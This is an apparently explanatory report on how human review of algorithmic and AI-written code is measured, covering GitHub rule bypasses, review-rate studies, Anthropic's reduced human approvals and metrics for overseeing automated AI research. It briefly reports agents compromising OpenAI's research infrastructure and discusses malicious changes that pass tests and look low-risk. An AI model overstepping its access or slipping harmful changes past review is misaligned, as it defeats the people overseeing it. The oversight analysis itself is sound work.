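Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, doubts that better definitions of review can solve the problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveys 41 policies and finds three main approaches. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require officials to keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that all three depend on abilities people mostly lack. In the research he reviews, people often follow bad algorithmic advice and override good advice, and explanations of how an algorithm works do not reliably help them tell the two apart.

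Green argues that requiring human review can make matters worse if the reviewers can't do the job. A human reviewer reassures the public, so an agency can adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm that it might otherwise have had to abandon. When something goes wrong, blame can fall on the official who approved the output rather than on the people who chose or built the system. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say before the system went into use.

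Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the planted commands, which supports Green's premise for one kind of review. But human performance varies widely with the task, as it did in the programming study with silent defects. Such results are more a reason to test a particular form of oversight before relying on it, as Green proposes, than to assume that people will always fail. The District Court's 2021 ruling is closer to what Green fears. The court accepted Uber's uncontested description of human review, so Article 22 did not cover its decisions and the drivers lost their claim to an explanation.

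The appeal supports the best argument for keeping review duties, which is that they oblige a company to name the people who made a decision and show what they did, giving an injured person something to challenge. The drivers won because Uber couldn't substantiate its own account. They did not have to prove that ERAF was inaccurate, which would have been very hard without access to it. The court also held Uber responsible, not the two employees in Kraków, so a review duty need not make the reviewer a scapegoat.

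This defence works only if courts and regulators demand evidence and people can afford to bring a case. The drivers had the support of a union and a campaign group. Records also don't improve a reviewer's judgement. A company could document every review in detail while its reviewers miss most of the errors. Planted tests before launch would partly meet Green's objection, provided the company is prepared to redesign or drop the system if reviewers fail them.

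## Human review of pull requests in open-source AI projects

Uber could not show the Amsterdam court what its staff had examined before closing three drivers' accounts. Software projects keep much better records of review. A developer, or an agent working for one, usually proposes a change to a repository (a project's shared store of code) as a pull request, which others can review before someone merges it. The hosting service records who reviewed the change, what they wrote and who merged it. These records are public in open-source projects, so researchers can compare review across hundreds of organisations.

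### How a repository states its rule

On GitHub, a widely used code-hosting service, administrators can turn a review policy into settings that block a merge until the right people approve it. According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, an administrator can require:

- a minimum number of approvals from people with permission to change the code
- approval from a code owner, the person or team responsible for the affected files
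- approval from particular teams when a change touches certain files or folders
- approval by someone other than the last person to add code
- a new approval whenever someone alters the change after a review

If neither of the last two settings is on, a reviewer can approve 50 lines, the author can add 500 more, and the log will still show the pull request as approved.

An administrator can also let certain roles, teams or automated apps bypass a ruleset. Under branch protection, GitHub's older system, the restrictions don't apply to administrators by default, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*. A project can therefore require review of every change while its most senior developers merge their own work without review.

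Anyone who can read a repository can view its rulesets, and the history of a public repository shows the reviews and comments on each pull request. GitHub also logs whether each change passed, failed or bypassed the rules. GitHub's *Repository rules insight enhancements* (2023) describes the addition of the names of people who approved or rejected a pull request, and its *Rule insights dashboard generally available* (2026) describes charts of bypasses over time and of the people who bypass most often. The log and charts are in a repository's settings, which outsiders normally can't open. An analyst with access should count only bypasses of the approval rule, because other rules may have nothing to do with review. For example, the sample record in GitHub's *Rule suites* includes a rule about the format of authors' email addresses.

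### How Scorecard checks the rule and the practice

OpenSSF, a foundation that works on the security of open-source software, publishes a free tool called Scorecard. Every week, OpenSSF uses it to scan a million open-source projects, chosen by how much other software depends on them. Scorecard scores each project from 0 to 10 on a series of checks, two of which concern review.

OpenSSF's Branch-Protection check scores the rules a project sets for changes to its code. A project that requires one reviewer can earn up to 6 points if it meets the other conditions at that level. Higher scores require automatic tests, a second reviewer, approval from code owners and, for full marks, a rule that also binds administrators. A scan without administrator access can't read some of the older branch protection settings, and OpenSSF says the check then scores the project as if it had met those requirements.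 An outsider's scan could therefore give full marks to a project whose administrators are exempt.

The Code-Review check covers roughly the last 30 changes. A change counts as reviewed if it has a recorded approval or if someone other than the author merged it, which OpenSSF calls "implicit review". Reviews by AI systems don't count because, according to OpenSSF, they give no confidence that a second person understands the code. The check deducts 7 points for one unreviewed change by a human and the remaining 3 for a second.

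This score is better at flagging missed reviews than at measuring how common they are. A project that skipped review on two of 30 changes scores 0, the same as one that never reviews anything. If a project leaves 5% of its changes unreviewed, it still has about a one-in-five chance of a perfect score, because a sample of 30 changes may include none of the unreviewed ones.

Comparing Scorecard's check of a project's review rule with its check of actual reviews is more informative than reading either alone. When the rule is strong but the review record is poor, this suggests that people bypass the rule or that the project adopted it only recently. A good record under a weak rule suggests that the team reviews by habit. The comparison works only if the tool measures practice separately from the rule. However, a sample report in Scorecard's documentation gives Code-Review full marks because "branch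 protection for default branch is enabled", which infers the practice from the rule.

### Reviews and comments at 224 organisations

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes audits in which people explain the work they are responsible for. As background, the paper measures review practice on a much larger scale, using public GitHub records from 224 organisations with prominent AI projects. These organisations merged between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests in each quarter of the study. The paper compares January to March 2024, before coding agents were in wide use, with October 2025 to June 2026.

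They used two measures:

- review rate = merged pull requests with a formal review by a person other than the author ÷ all merged pull requests
- comment rate = inline comments by human reviewers ÷ thousands of changed lines, in merged pull requests that a person reviewed

Reviewers attach inline comments to particular lines of code. The researchers counted at most 20 inline comments per reviewer on each pull request, so that one long argument couldn't dominate the results. They also ignored activity more than eight weeks after the author opened the pull request, so that old and new pull requests had the same time to attract comments.

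To identify AI use, the researchers looked for traces such as an agent's signature in the change or an agent's account as the author. By the second quarter of 2026, about 17% of pull requests had such traces. The researchers separated out 42 accounts that each had at least 300 merged pull requests in some quarter. Most accounts of this kind use automation, but the researchers classified them by volume, whether or not they showed signs of AI.

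The last two columns of the table come from dividing the study's monthly totals.

| Merged pull requests | Review rate | Comments per 1,000 lines | Lines per reviewed pull request | Comments per reviewed pull request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024, excluding high-volume accounts | 78% | 3.96 | 366 | 1.45 |
| June 2026, no AI detected | 79% | 1.82 | 603 | 1.10 |
| June 2026, AI detected | 71% | 1.44 | 772 | 1.11 |
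| June 2026, high-volume accounts | 20% | 0.80 | 732 | 0.59 |

The review rate for changes without detected AI use stayed near 80% throughout, while the rate for changes with detected AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted each repository by its number of core contributors instead of its number of pull requests, so that contributors counted about equally. With this weighting, both rates were 78% in June 2026. The gap is probably due to a few busy repositories that merge many AI-assisted changes with little review, rather than a general habit of merging AI code that way.

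Review looks less common in other open-source data. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI were closed without explicit review, and that those from developers with little ownership of the code received less scrutiny than those from core members. GitHub also uses "closed" for pull requests that nobody merged, so this result isn't directly comparable with a review rate for merged changes.

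People reviewed about 50% of the high-volume accounts' merged changes in early 2024, but less than 30% in most of 2026. In 332 repositories active in every quarter, the typical rate was about 40%. The rest of the decline came from other repositories, where people reviewed about 13% of these accounts' merged changes in June 2026.

These accounts also produced a growing share of merged pull requests, from 5% in early 2024 to 15% in the second quarter of 2026. The review rate across all groups fell from about 76% to 69%, even though it barely changed among the other accounts. A project that reports its review rate only for ordinary developers would miss this decline.

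### Coverage and depth

The review rate measures coverage (the share of changes somebody reviewed) but not depth (how closely they looked). Suppose a team merges 100 pull requests a month, averaging 400 lines each, and its reviewers spend 40 hours on 80 of them. With the help of agents, the team later merges 200 a month, averaging 600 lines each, and its reviewers spend the same 40 hours on 160 of them. The review rate is still 80%, but reviewers now spend half as long on each pull request they review, even though the average pull request is longer.

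| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Review rate | 80% | 80% |
| Minutes per reviewed pull request | 30 | 15 |
| Minutes per 100 lines | 7.5 | 2.5 |

Review coverage has not changed, but each line of code gets less attention. GitHub's public records don't include reading time, so Bodkin and colleagues used comments as a proxy for attention. By June 2026, the comment rate had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for changes with detected AI use and 46% for those without. The fall was similar in the constant set of repositories, to 36% and 52%, so new projects with looser review habits can't explain it.

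Inline comments are an imperfect measure of careful review because a reviewer can read a sound change closely and have nothing to say. Outside the high-volume accounts, only 20% to 26% of merged pull requests had an inline comment by a human, and at least half had a formal review without one. If a policy required review of every pull request, the effective review rate would probably be between roughly a quarter (the share with a comment) and three quarters (the share with a review). Even the lower figure may be too high, since someone can correct a spelling mistake without considering what the code does.

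### Other reasons for fewer comments

Bodkin and colleagues call the decline "suggestive of reduced attention", and several other explanations fit the same data.

Larger pull requests account for much of the fall in comments per line. The average reviewed pull request without detected AI use grew by 65%, and those with detected AI use were more than twice the size of the early 2024 average. In both groups, comments per reviewed pull request fell by about a quarter, while comments per line fell by more than half.

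That may not matter if the additional lines didn't need review. The researchers included generated files and code copied from other projects, which reviewers may reasonably skip. They capped each pull request at 20,000 lines, but a few very large ones could still raise the average considerably. A fairer test would leave out generated and copied files and compare changes of similar size.

Undetected AI use mainly affects the comparison between the groups with and without detected AI use. OpenAI's Codex command-line tool leaves no trackable mark by default, and some ways of merging code erase the marks that other tools leave, so the group without detected AI use contains an unknown amount of AI-written code. Regular contributors with no detected AI use submitted a median of 2.3 times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024, which would be surprising if they wrote it all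 by hand. Mislabelling can't explain the overall decline, because the comment rate for both groups combined doesn't depend on the labels, and in June 2026 it was about 44% of its earlier level.

Reviewers may also discuss changes in places that the comment rate doesn't cover, such as the summary at the end of a review, a chat or a meeting. This would explain the decline only if more of the discussion had moved there since 2024. An analyst could check by counting the summaries and asking a sample of reviewers where they had raised their concerns. Pull request authors may also now ask the agent some questions before they open the request. That could be real examination, but it wouldn't be review by a second person.

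AI review could have the same effect. If an AI reviewer has pointed out a missing test, a person has less to add, and the code may be just as good as before. The researchers tracked AI reviews separately but didn't publish how common they were. Comparing pull requests with and without an AI review in the same repository would show whether people comment less when an AI comments first.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

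Reviewers' workload is clearer in a private company's records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Ten months later the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

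The company also had more people writing code, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times the earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

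The percentages understate the increase in code merged without human review. If the earlier shares apply to the early 2025 baseline, 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review. For every 100 pull requests in that period there were later 310, of which about 99 had no human review, a ninefold increase. The number with a written human comment also rose, from 39 to about 65. People at the company were doing more review than before, but review grew more slowly than the number of pull requests.

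The typical reviewer continued to write comments in about three reviews a month, while the number of approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

He and colleagues also compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Pull requests the company had labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than the others and were just as likely to get a human review, so reviewers there don't seem to have treated AI code more casually. As in the open-source study after weighting, human review appears to have thinned across all the code, as would happen if reviewers were overloaded.

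Careful review also remained slow. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes with a commented human review took at least 63 hours from the first work on the code to merging. This threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall figure recovered because a growing share of changes merged without such a review. An organisation that tracks only its average time to merge could mistake this for faster reviewing.

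The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, but this measure excludes defects that nobody has noticed or that someone fixed another way. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they don't rule out slower damage. They studied one company with generous AI budgets and strong enthusiasm for the tools, so the results may not apply elsewhere.

### What developers report

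Surveys can ask how well reviewers understood the code, which neither set of records shows. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a November 2026 survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers. In the survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. However, 58% said they understand the code's intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests.

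A merge history would list all of these people as reviewers, regardless of how much they understood. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the rest of the system, so giving reviewers more time per pull request might not be enough.

CodeRabbit sponsored the survey and sells AI code review, so it benefits from the finding that 45% of respondents consider review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. It also benefits from the finding that 47% work at organisations where agents review their own code, because it sells an alternative. The answers are self-reported, so they can't show what share of pull requests people reviewed or understood.

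### Matching the rule to the merge

Bodkin and colleagues did not compare each repository's written rule with what its developers did, so the review gap can't be calculated from their 80% figure. For example, two projects could each merge 1,000 pull requests, 800 of them reviewed and approved by people. If one project requires approval for all 1,000, its gap is 20%. If the other requires approval only for the 700 that affect its main product, and reviewers approve 665 of those and 135 others, its gap is 5%.

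| | Rule covers every change | Rule covers 700 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Review rate, as the study measures it | 80% | 80% |
| Required review rate | 100% | 70% |
| Recorded review rate | 80% | 95% |
| In-scope changes that bypassed review | 200 | 35 |

To calculate the lower rows for real projects, a researcher would need to know which rule was in force on the date of each merge, which files it covered, who was allowed to bypass it, who approved the change and which version they saw. A formal review may not count as a required approval, because a reviewer can comment without approving, and GitHub's approval rule counts only approvals from people with permission to change the code.

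Much of the data is available. Current rulesets are public, and Scorecard's weekly results provide a rough history of how strict each project's rules were. What's missing is mostly the log of bypasses, which projects would have to share. A project whose policy exists only in a handbook can still measure its compliance by using the "Evaluate" mode described in GitHub's *Managing rulesets for a repository*. This mode shows which changes would have failed a rule, without blocking them.

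The date of the rule is especially important when a policy changes during the study. Late in the period He and colleagues examined, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Human review fell from 89% to 68%, and some of that fall may have occurred because the company chose to require less of it. The published figures don't show how much.

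## The Claude Code team's decision to require fewer human approvals

Anthropic's Claude Code team has deliberately reduced the number of changes that need a person's approval. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang, Osmani and Lunt (2026) explain the decision and report that the team now reverts (undoes after merging) a smaller share of changes. Measuring the review gap against the team's current policy would not reveal this decision, because the measure excludes changes that no longer need a person's approval.

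Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's own code, and people can't read code as fast as agents produce it. The problem is greatest in Anthropic's main repository, where Anthropic (2026) reports that merges rose from an average of about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 a day in September. The September figure seems to be a peak, because the company's chart, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, shows about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on 9 September. Even at 17,000 a day, reviewing each change for five minutes would take about 177 people working eight-hour days.

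Claude Code has its own repository, so those numbers reflect conditions at the company rather than the effect of the team's policy. In the Claude Code repository, merged pull requests more than doubled from June to September, while the share the team reverted fell by more than 40%.

### How a change gets approved

A typical change now goes through these steps:

1. Before opening a pull request, Claude runs the tests and builds the program. A second agent, which hasn't seen the first one's conversation, reviews the change.
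2. On every pull request, automated tests run again. Several agents look for bugs, other agents vote on each finding, and a separate review covers security. A failed test or an unresolved finding blocks the merge.
3. A classifier assesses the risk and decides whether the change needs approval from no person, one or two.
4. After a final round of tests, the change merges behind a feature flag, a switch that can turn it off without altering the code. Anthropic's employees use it first, and it then reaches customers in stages.

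新智元's *Claude能自己批代码了！8个月前还说那是人的事* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's review tools, gives examples of the tiers. Changes to documentation or to internal features not yet public need no human approval. Medium-risk changes need approval from one person, and a small group of critical changes needs approval from two. Changes to code for billing, authentication and the automated tests always need approval from at least one person, whatever tier the classifier assigns. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a software developer's critique of the process, paddo (2026) adds the program's automatic updater to that list and reports that an agent's approval never counts as a person's.

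The team's rule for authors is "You land it, you own it", where "land" means merge. The author and the engineer on call watch the change after release and fix or reverse it if something breaks. This makes a person answerable for the result, but it isn't evidence that they read the change.

### What the team measures

The team's goal is for most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, without an increase in reverts or incidents. Wang and colleagues track the human time spent by counting human approvals per pull request and human comments, and by measuring how long a pull request waits for a person. Reverts and incidents serve as a safeguard, because a rise in them would mean the team had only moved the work from reviewing code to repairing it.

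In the study of 224 open-source organisations, a fall in comments was a possible sign that reviewers were becoming less attentive. In the Claude Code team's case, the same fall would count as saved effort, provided that reverts and incidents stay low.

The team reports the median and 95th percentile number of approvals per pull request. If 55 of 100 pull requests merged with no human approval, 35 with one and 10 with two, the median would be zero and the 95th percentile two. Both figures would be the same even if the classifier had sent the ten safest changes to two people and the ten most dangerous to nobody.

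Reviews are also harder to count when the author can be the only person involved. If an agent wrote the code, the engineer who asked for it may be the first human to read it, and that can be a real review. But the engineer also wants the change merged and may share the agent's misunderstanding of the task. An organisation should report author reviews separately from reviews by a second person, because they offer different protection.

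### The case for fewer approvals

Wang and colleagues argue that "did a human read the code?" is "an imprecise proxy" for asking what could go wrong with a change and which check would catch it. A test on a particular operating system will catch a failure there that a person reading the change would probably miss. A spelling correction in the billing folder carries little risk, but a rule based only on file locations would still require the billing team to review it.

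Requiring approval for everything also means each change gets less attention. Reviewers with 100 hours a month can spend an average of three minutes per change if they must review 2,000, or 15 minutes if they must review only 400.

The old requirement didn't guarantee careful reading either. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which announced its machine reviewer in March 2026, says customers reported that many pull requests got "skims rather than deep reads". 新智元 reports that the share of pull requests receiving useful comments rose from 16% to 54% after machine review began. In the blog post *code review in the age of agents*, the developer jbohnslav admits to planning to review a 10,000-line pull request and never getting to it, and recommends approving such changes if the tests and other checks find no serious problems. If people already behave this way, openly requiring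 no approval is more honest than collecting approvals from people who haven't read the code.

According to paddo, the team also turns every past incident into a test case for its machine reviewer, and rejects any change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model that doesn't raise its score. Few organisations test human reviewers this way. The tests give direct evidence of how often the machine reviewer catches faults, but only for kinds of fault that somebody has already found.

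### What could explain the fall in reverts

The share of changes that a team reverts depends on more than the quality of the code:

reverted share = share of changes with a fault × share of those faults that someone notices × share of noticed faults that the team fixes by reverting

Suppose 10% of changes have a fault, people notice 60% of the faults, and the team reverts half of the ones they notice, so it reverts 3% of all changes. If people notice only 36% of the faults, that share falls to 1.8%, a drop of 40%, although the code is no better. Reading less code could make people notice fewer faults, because people who know the code are better placed to recognise a fault later. It should also let more faults through, which would raise reverts, so the net effect is uncertain.

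The last term can change too, because the team may respond to a fault by writing a repair or switching off the feature flag instead of reverting the change. The team has less reason to revert when an agent can write a repair in minutes.

The reverted share also depends on how agents divide their work. If they split each piece of work into two pull requests and the number of faulty ones stayed the same, merges would double and the reverted share would halve, which is close to what the team reported. Pull requests in the open-source study grew larger over time, so splitting may not be the explanation, but the team could help settle the question by publishing the typical size of its pull requests. The number of reverts can also rise while their share falls. If merges exactly doubled and the reverted share fell by exactly 40%, the team would be reverting 20% more changes than before.

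Claude also improved during these months. Willison added model release dates to Anthropic's chart, including Opus 5 in July and Fable 5.1 at the start of September. Better models could have reduced faults enough to hide any harm from cutting human review. *When code review starts looking like test infrastructure* (claudenews, 2026), an anonymous commentary, suggests that the team may also have become better at choosing low-risk work for agents, or that the staged release may absorb failures before they become visible incidents.

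A randomised test would separate these effects. The team could send a random tenth of the changes in the no-approval tier to a careful human reviewer and count the faults the reviewer finds that automated checks missed. This would measure what the team loses by not requiring human review, without waiting for something to break.

### Faults that nobody reverts

Some faults take months to appear, such as a security weakness that no attacker has found yet. Others may be deliberate. A change that secretly copies passwords to an outside server could pass every test and work normally for users, so nobody would have a reason to revert it. An attacker would also try to make such a change look low-risk.

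The team's other safeguards partly address this objection. Incident counts include serious failures that the team repaired without a revert. Releasing to employees first gives them a chance to find a fault while few people are exposed, and fast rollback shortens the time a fault can do damage. These safeguards work best for faults that are visible and reversible. Rolling back the program doesn't recover stolen passwords, and the team can count an incident only after somebody discovers it.

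Rare incidents are also hard to track statistically. Suppose one change in 2,000 causes a serious incident, and less human review doubles the rate to one in 1,000. The team would need to compare about 47,000 changes under each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level. Even a busy team could therefore conclude little about the most serious risks from a few months without an obvious rise in incidents.

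### When the classifier is wrong

If the written policy requires human review of risky changes, every risky change that the classifier releases without review adds to the review gap. If the policy requires only that the classifier decide, the same mistakes don't count towards the gap because they break no rule. An organisation should define risk in words that a person can apply independently, so that it can check the classifier's decisions against that definition.

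Requiring human approval for all changes to certain file paths limits the damage from such errors, but a change to a shared function could still break billing without touching a billing file. *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head* (claudenews, 2026) raises a similar concern that small changes to fragile old code may look safer than they are.

Reviewers can estimate the error rate in the no-approval tier by checking a random sample of changes, as they can for actions wrongly labelled routine. If they find no errors among n changes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. With a sample of 300, that is up to about 1%, or 200 wrongly released changes out of 20,000.

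### Claude reviewing Claude

Many practitioners accept that people should read less code but object to one company's models doing all the reviewing. A Reddit user quoted by 新智元 complained that people had been checking Claude's code because they didn't trust Claude to check itself. In *My Robot Army*, Bronsdon (2026) tells developers to stop reading changes except in truly critical systems, but recommends having a second family of models review them.

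The developer behind paddo reports that between 20 September and 27 October, a model from another company reviewed 51 changes or versions of changes after Claude had reviewed them. In 45 cases it found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment timed out, and another let a user read someone else's files.

These figures don't give the miss rate of Anthropic's process. The 44 serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and one large pull request accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews that found a serious bug. Some bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews. The developer also ran Claude at medium effort, without Anthropic's full set of checks. The results weren't compared with a second review by Claude, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit came from using a different model and how much from reviewing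 the code again. In the developer's separate benchmark, however, Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while a Google model passed them each time. If errors repeat in this way, several votes from one model are worth much less than the same number of independent votes.

More machine review isn't always better. One of the team's pull requests went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and prompts the author to rethink the change. About a quarter of the second model's findings in paddo's logs were wrong, so a person or a machine also has to check the reviewers' findings.

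Reading code also helps a team understand its system, a benefit that reverts can't measure. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) notes that teams used to learn how their system fitted together by reading one another's changes. Wang and colleagues accept that building this shared understanding is one of review's two purposes. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the Claude Code team says that nobody keeps a complete picture of the codebase in mind. A team could lose this understanding long before the loss affected the number of reverts.

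### The same policy as a product

Anthropic soon offered customers a similar choice. In March it had said that its machine reviewer would not approve pull requests, because that decision was for people. In August its product documentation still described findings as neither approving nor blocking a change, and its training guide *ai in the pr review loop* tells customers to keep requiring a code owner's approval. On 23 November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) announced that Claude could now approve routine changes where a team's policy allows it. Anthropic sells these tools, so it benefits if customers follow its example, but it also warns that the tools may miss bugs and security weaknesses.

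Under the new system, a file in the repository sets how many people must approve each kind of change. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, the documentation, lists several ways for a change to merge without a second person's review:

- The author can fill one of the required places, so a rule asking for one person may involve nobody else.
- If a rule asks for no people, a change written by a bot can merge without anyone looking at it.
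- If GitHub requires one approval, Claude's can be that approval.
- Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed, unless the policy makes a successful machine review a condition.

A GitHub repository can keep the same "one approval required" setting for years while the required rate of human review falls from 100% to zero, if machines start giving the approvals instead of people. Analysts therefore have to check whether a person gave each approval, as well as whether the code change met the rule.

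Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* that Anthropic advises most customers to begin in observe-only mode, which shows what the policy would decide but doesn't enforce it. While people still review every change, an organisation can test the policy by recording which changes it would have released and how many of those the reviewers corrected. If reviewers found faults in 15 of 1,200 changes the policy would have released, enforcing it would have let through at least 15 faulty changes. The true number could be much higher if the reviewers were approving most changes without reading them.

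### Reviewing more or requiring less

An organisation can close a review gap by examining more of the changes in scope or by putting fewer changes in scope. This invented team starts with a gap of 40% and reduces it to 10% in each of those ways:

| | At the start | After reviewing more | After requiring less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged changes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Changes that a person must review | 1,000 | 1,000 | 250 |
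| Of those, changes that a person examined | 600 | 900 | 225 |
| Required review rate | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Effective review rate | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Review gap | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Share of all changes examined | 60% | 90% | 22.5% |

The last row is the required review rate multiplied by the effective review rate, assuming that people examine only the changes in scope. It shows a difference that the review gap does not show. Requiring fewer reviews may still be the better choice if the 250 changes contain nearly all the danger and reviewers use the time they save to read them properly. But readers can judge that only if the organisation publishes the required and effective rates together for each period, with the date and reason for every policy change.

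When the policy is a file in the repository, the file's history records who loosened a rule and when. A classifier needs another check, because a new model or new instructions can change its decisions while the file stays the same. The team could keep 500 old changes and rerun the classifier on them every month. If the share of changes requiring human review falls from 40% to 25% for new work but only from 40% to 38% for the old changes, most of the fall comes from a safer mix of work. If both fall to 25%, the classifier has become more permissive.

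## Automated AI research: what laboratories are asked to measure and what they publish

The Claude Code team can undo most faulty changes by switching off a feature. AI companies also use agents to build new models, where mistakes are harder to reverse. The agents write training code, prepare data, run experiments and analyse results. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a flaw introduced during this work can end up in the trained model, where it may be impossible to detect and removing it requires retraining.

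Harm can also occur before a company releases a model. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service used for training, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). Rules that apply only after a model's public release do not cover this kind of risk.

Chan and colleagues expect automation to make oversight harder in some ways and easier in others. Agents produce more work that needs checking, and faster progress raises the stakes of each decision. Companies may also employ fewer researchers, who then know less about the details of their own systems. But agents leave fuller logs than people do, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human staff would not accept. Researchers who no longer write code could spend the time on oversight, but they could instead spend it making models more capable.

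### Four metrics that bear on review

To find out which effects dominate, Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for companies, governments and outside researchers. Four of them record something about human review:

- A permission list sets out which actions AI systems may take and how much human approval each one needs. It covers actions such as changing production code, starting training runs, deploying models and opening sensitive data. The company also records notable exceptions.
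- Time allocation is the share of researchers' working time that goes to each activity, including reviewing AI-generated work. Software would collect the data, possibly with an AI system classifying what is on each researcher's screen.
- A survey on high-stakes decisions asks how AI contributed to choices such as launching a training run or dividing computing power between teams. It can also ask what oversight people exercised over the AI.
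- An oversight retrospective follows a random selection of AI-generated outputs. For each one, the company records whether a person reviewed it, what kind of review it was, how much AI helped the reviewer, and when any defects came to light.

None of these records is enough on its own to calculate the review gap. A permission list contains rules but no counts, and Chan and colleagues warn that it may not match practice, because managers may grant exceptions easily and reviewers may approve without much thought. But the list does show what review is required, which the other records do not, so the gap can be calculated by combining them.

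### From a permission list to a review gap

Suppose an invented laboratory's agents take 50,000 actions in a month. Its permission list and review records show the following:

| Agent action | Rule | Actions | Actions with a recorded human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launching a large training run | A person approves each one | 50 | 50 |
| Changing code that trains or tests models | A person approves each one | 4,950 | 3,950 |
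| Running a small experiment | No approval needed | 45,000 | Not applicable |

The list puts 5,000 actions in scope, so the required review rate is 10%. People made a recorded decision on 4,000 of them, so the recorded review rate is 80%.

Time allocation can then set an upper limit on the effective review rate. Suppose researchers spent 600 hours that month reviewing AI-generated work, and an adequate review takes at least 15 minutes on average. They could have adequately reviewed no more than 2,400 actions, or 48% of those in scope, so the review gap is at least 52 percentage points. Bypass accounts for 20 of those points and rubber-stamping for at least 32. The true gap is probably larger, because some of the 600 hours will have gone to small experiments that needed no review.

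The ceiling depends heavily on the 15-minute figure. At ten minutes, it would be 72%.

An average across all actions also hides whether the most important ones were examined. The 50 training runs make up only 1% of the actions in scope, so leaving all of them unexamined would have lowered the effective rate by at most one percentage point. They need a separate figure, and because there are so few, the laboratory could survey the people who made each decision instead of drawing a sample. Chan and colleagues suggest building the questions into the existing sign-off.

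Survey answers are weaker evidence than logs. Researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations. In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's use of a staff survey to support its conclusions about the risks of automated research. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and people's difficulty giving calibrated answers. A survey about human review would have the same problems, and respondents would also be judging their own diligence.

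### A defect retrospective, split by level of review

A retrospective can show whether review makes a difference. In an invented example, a laboratory follows 1,000 agent-written changes for six months, and no change has more than one defect.

| Human review | Changes | Defects found in review | Found later, before use | Found in use | Share with a known defect | Share with a defect that got past review |
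|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 6% | 6% |
| Quick look | 400 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 8% | 6% |
| Detailed | 200 | 24 | 3 | 3 | 15% | 3% |

Known defects are most common among the changes that got a detailed review, mainly because those reviewers were looking for them. The last column is more useful because it leaves out the defects that reviewers stopped. Detailed reviews stopped 24 of the 30 known defects in their group (80%), while quick looks stopped 8 of 32 (25%). Changes that got a quick look were as likely to carry a known defect forward as changes that nobody had looked at.

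This doesn't prove that quick looks are useless. The laboratory may have sent its riskier changes to reviewers, in which case the unreviewed ones were safer to begin with. The difference between 6% and 3% could also be chance, since its margin of error is about 3.3 points. The table includes only defects that were eventually found, and Chan and colleagues note that tests and monitoring may be better at catching people's mistakes than AI's, which would leave some AI defects out of every row.

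Repeating the exercise would help explain a change in the defect rate. If defects get past review at a higher rate at every level, the agents' work has probably become worse or harder to check, so it needs more oversight. If the rate at each level stays the same but the overall rate rises because more changes get no review, the laboratory is doing less oversight. Each group of changes needs the same follow-up period, or the newest changes will appear to have the fewest defects because theirs have had less time to surface.

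### Feasibility, privacy and the meaning of "review"

Chan and colleagues rate each metric for feasibility and for sensitivity, meaning how much a company might lose by disclosing the results.

| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity | A weakness they identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission list | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Written permissions may differ from practice |
| Time allocation | Moderate | Low to moderate | Time spent does not show the quality of the work |
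| Survey on high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High | Judgements of AI's role are subjective |
| Oversight retrospective | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Companies may define defects and review differently |

Permission lists are relatively easy because a company that deploys agents already has to decide what they may do. The retrospective takes the most effort. People and AI often write different parts of the same work, so the company needs a way to label who wrote what. Defects in code are fairly easy to define, but researchers may disagree about whether an analysis is flawed, and an error in a scientific paper may be found only long after publication.

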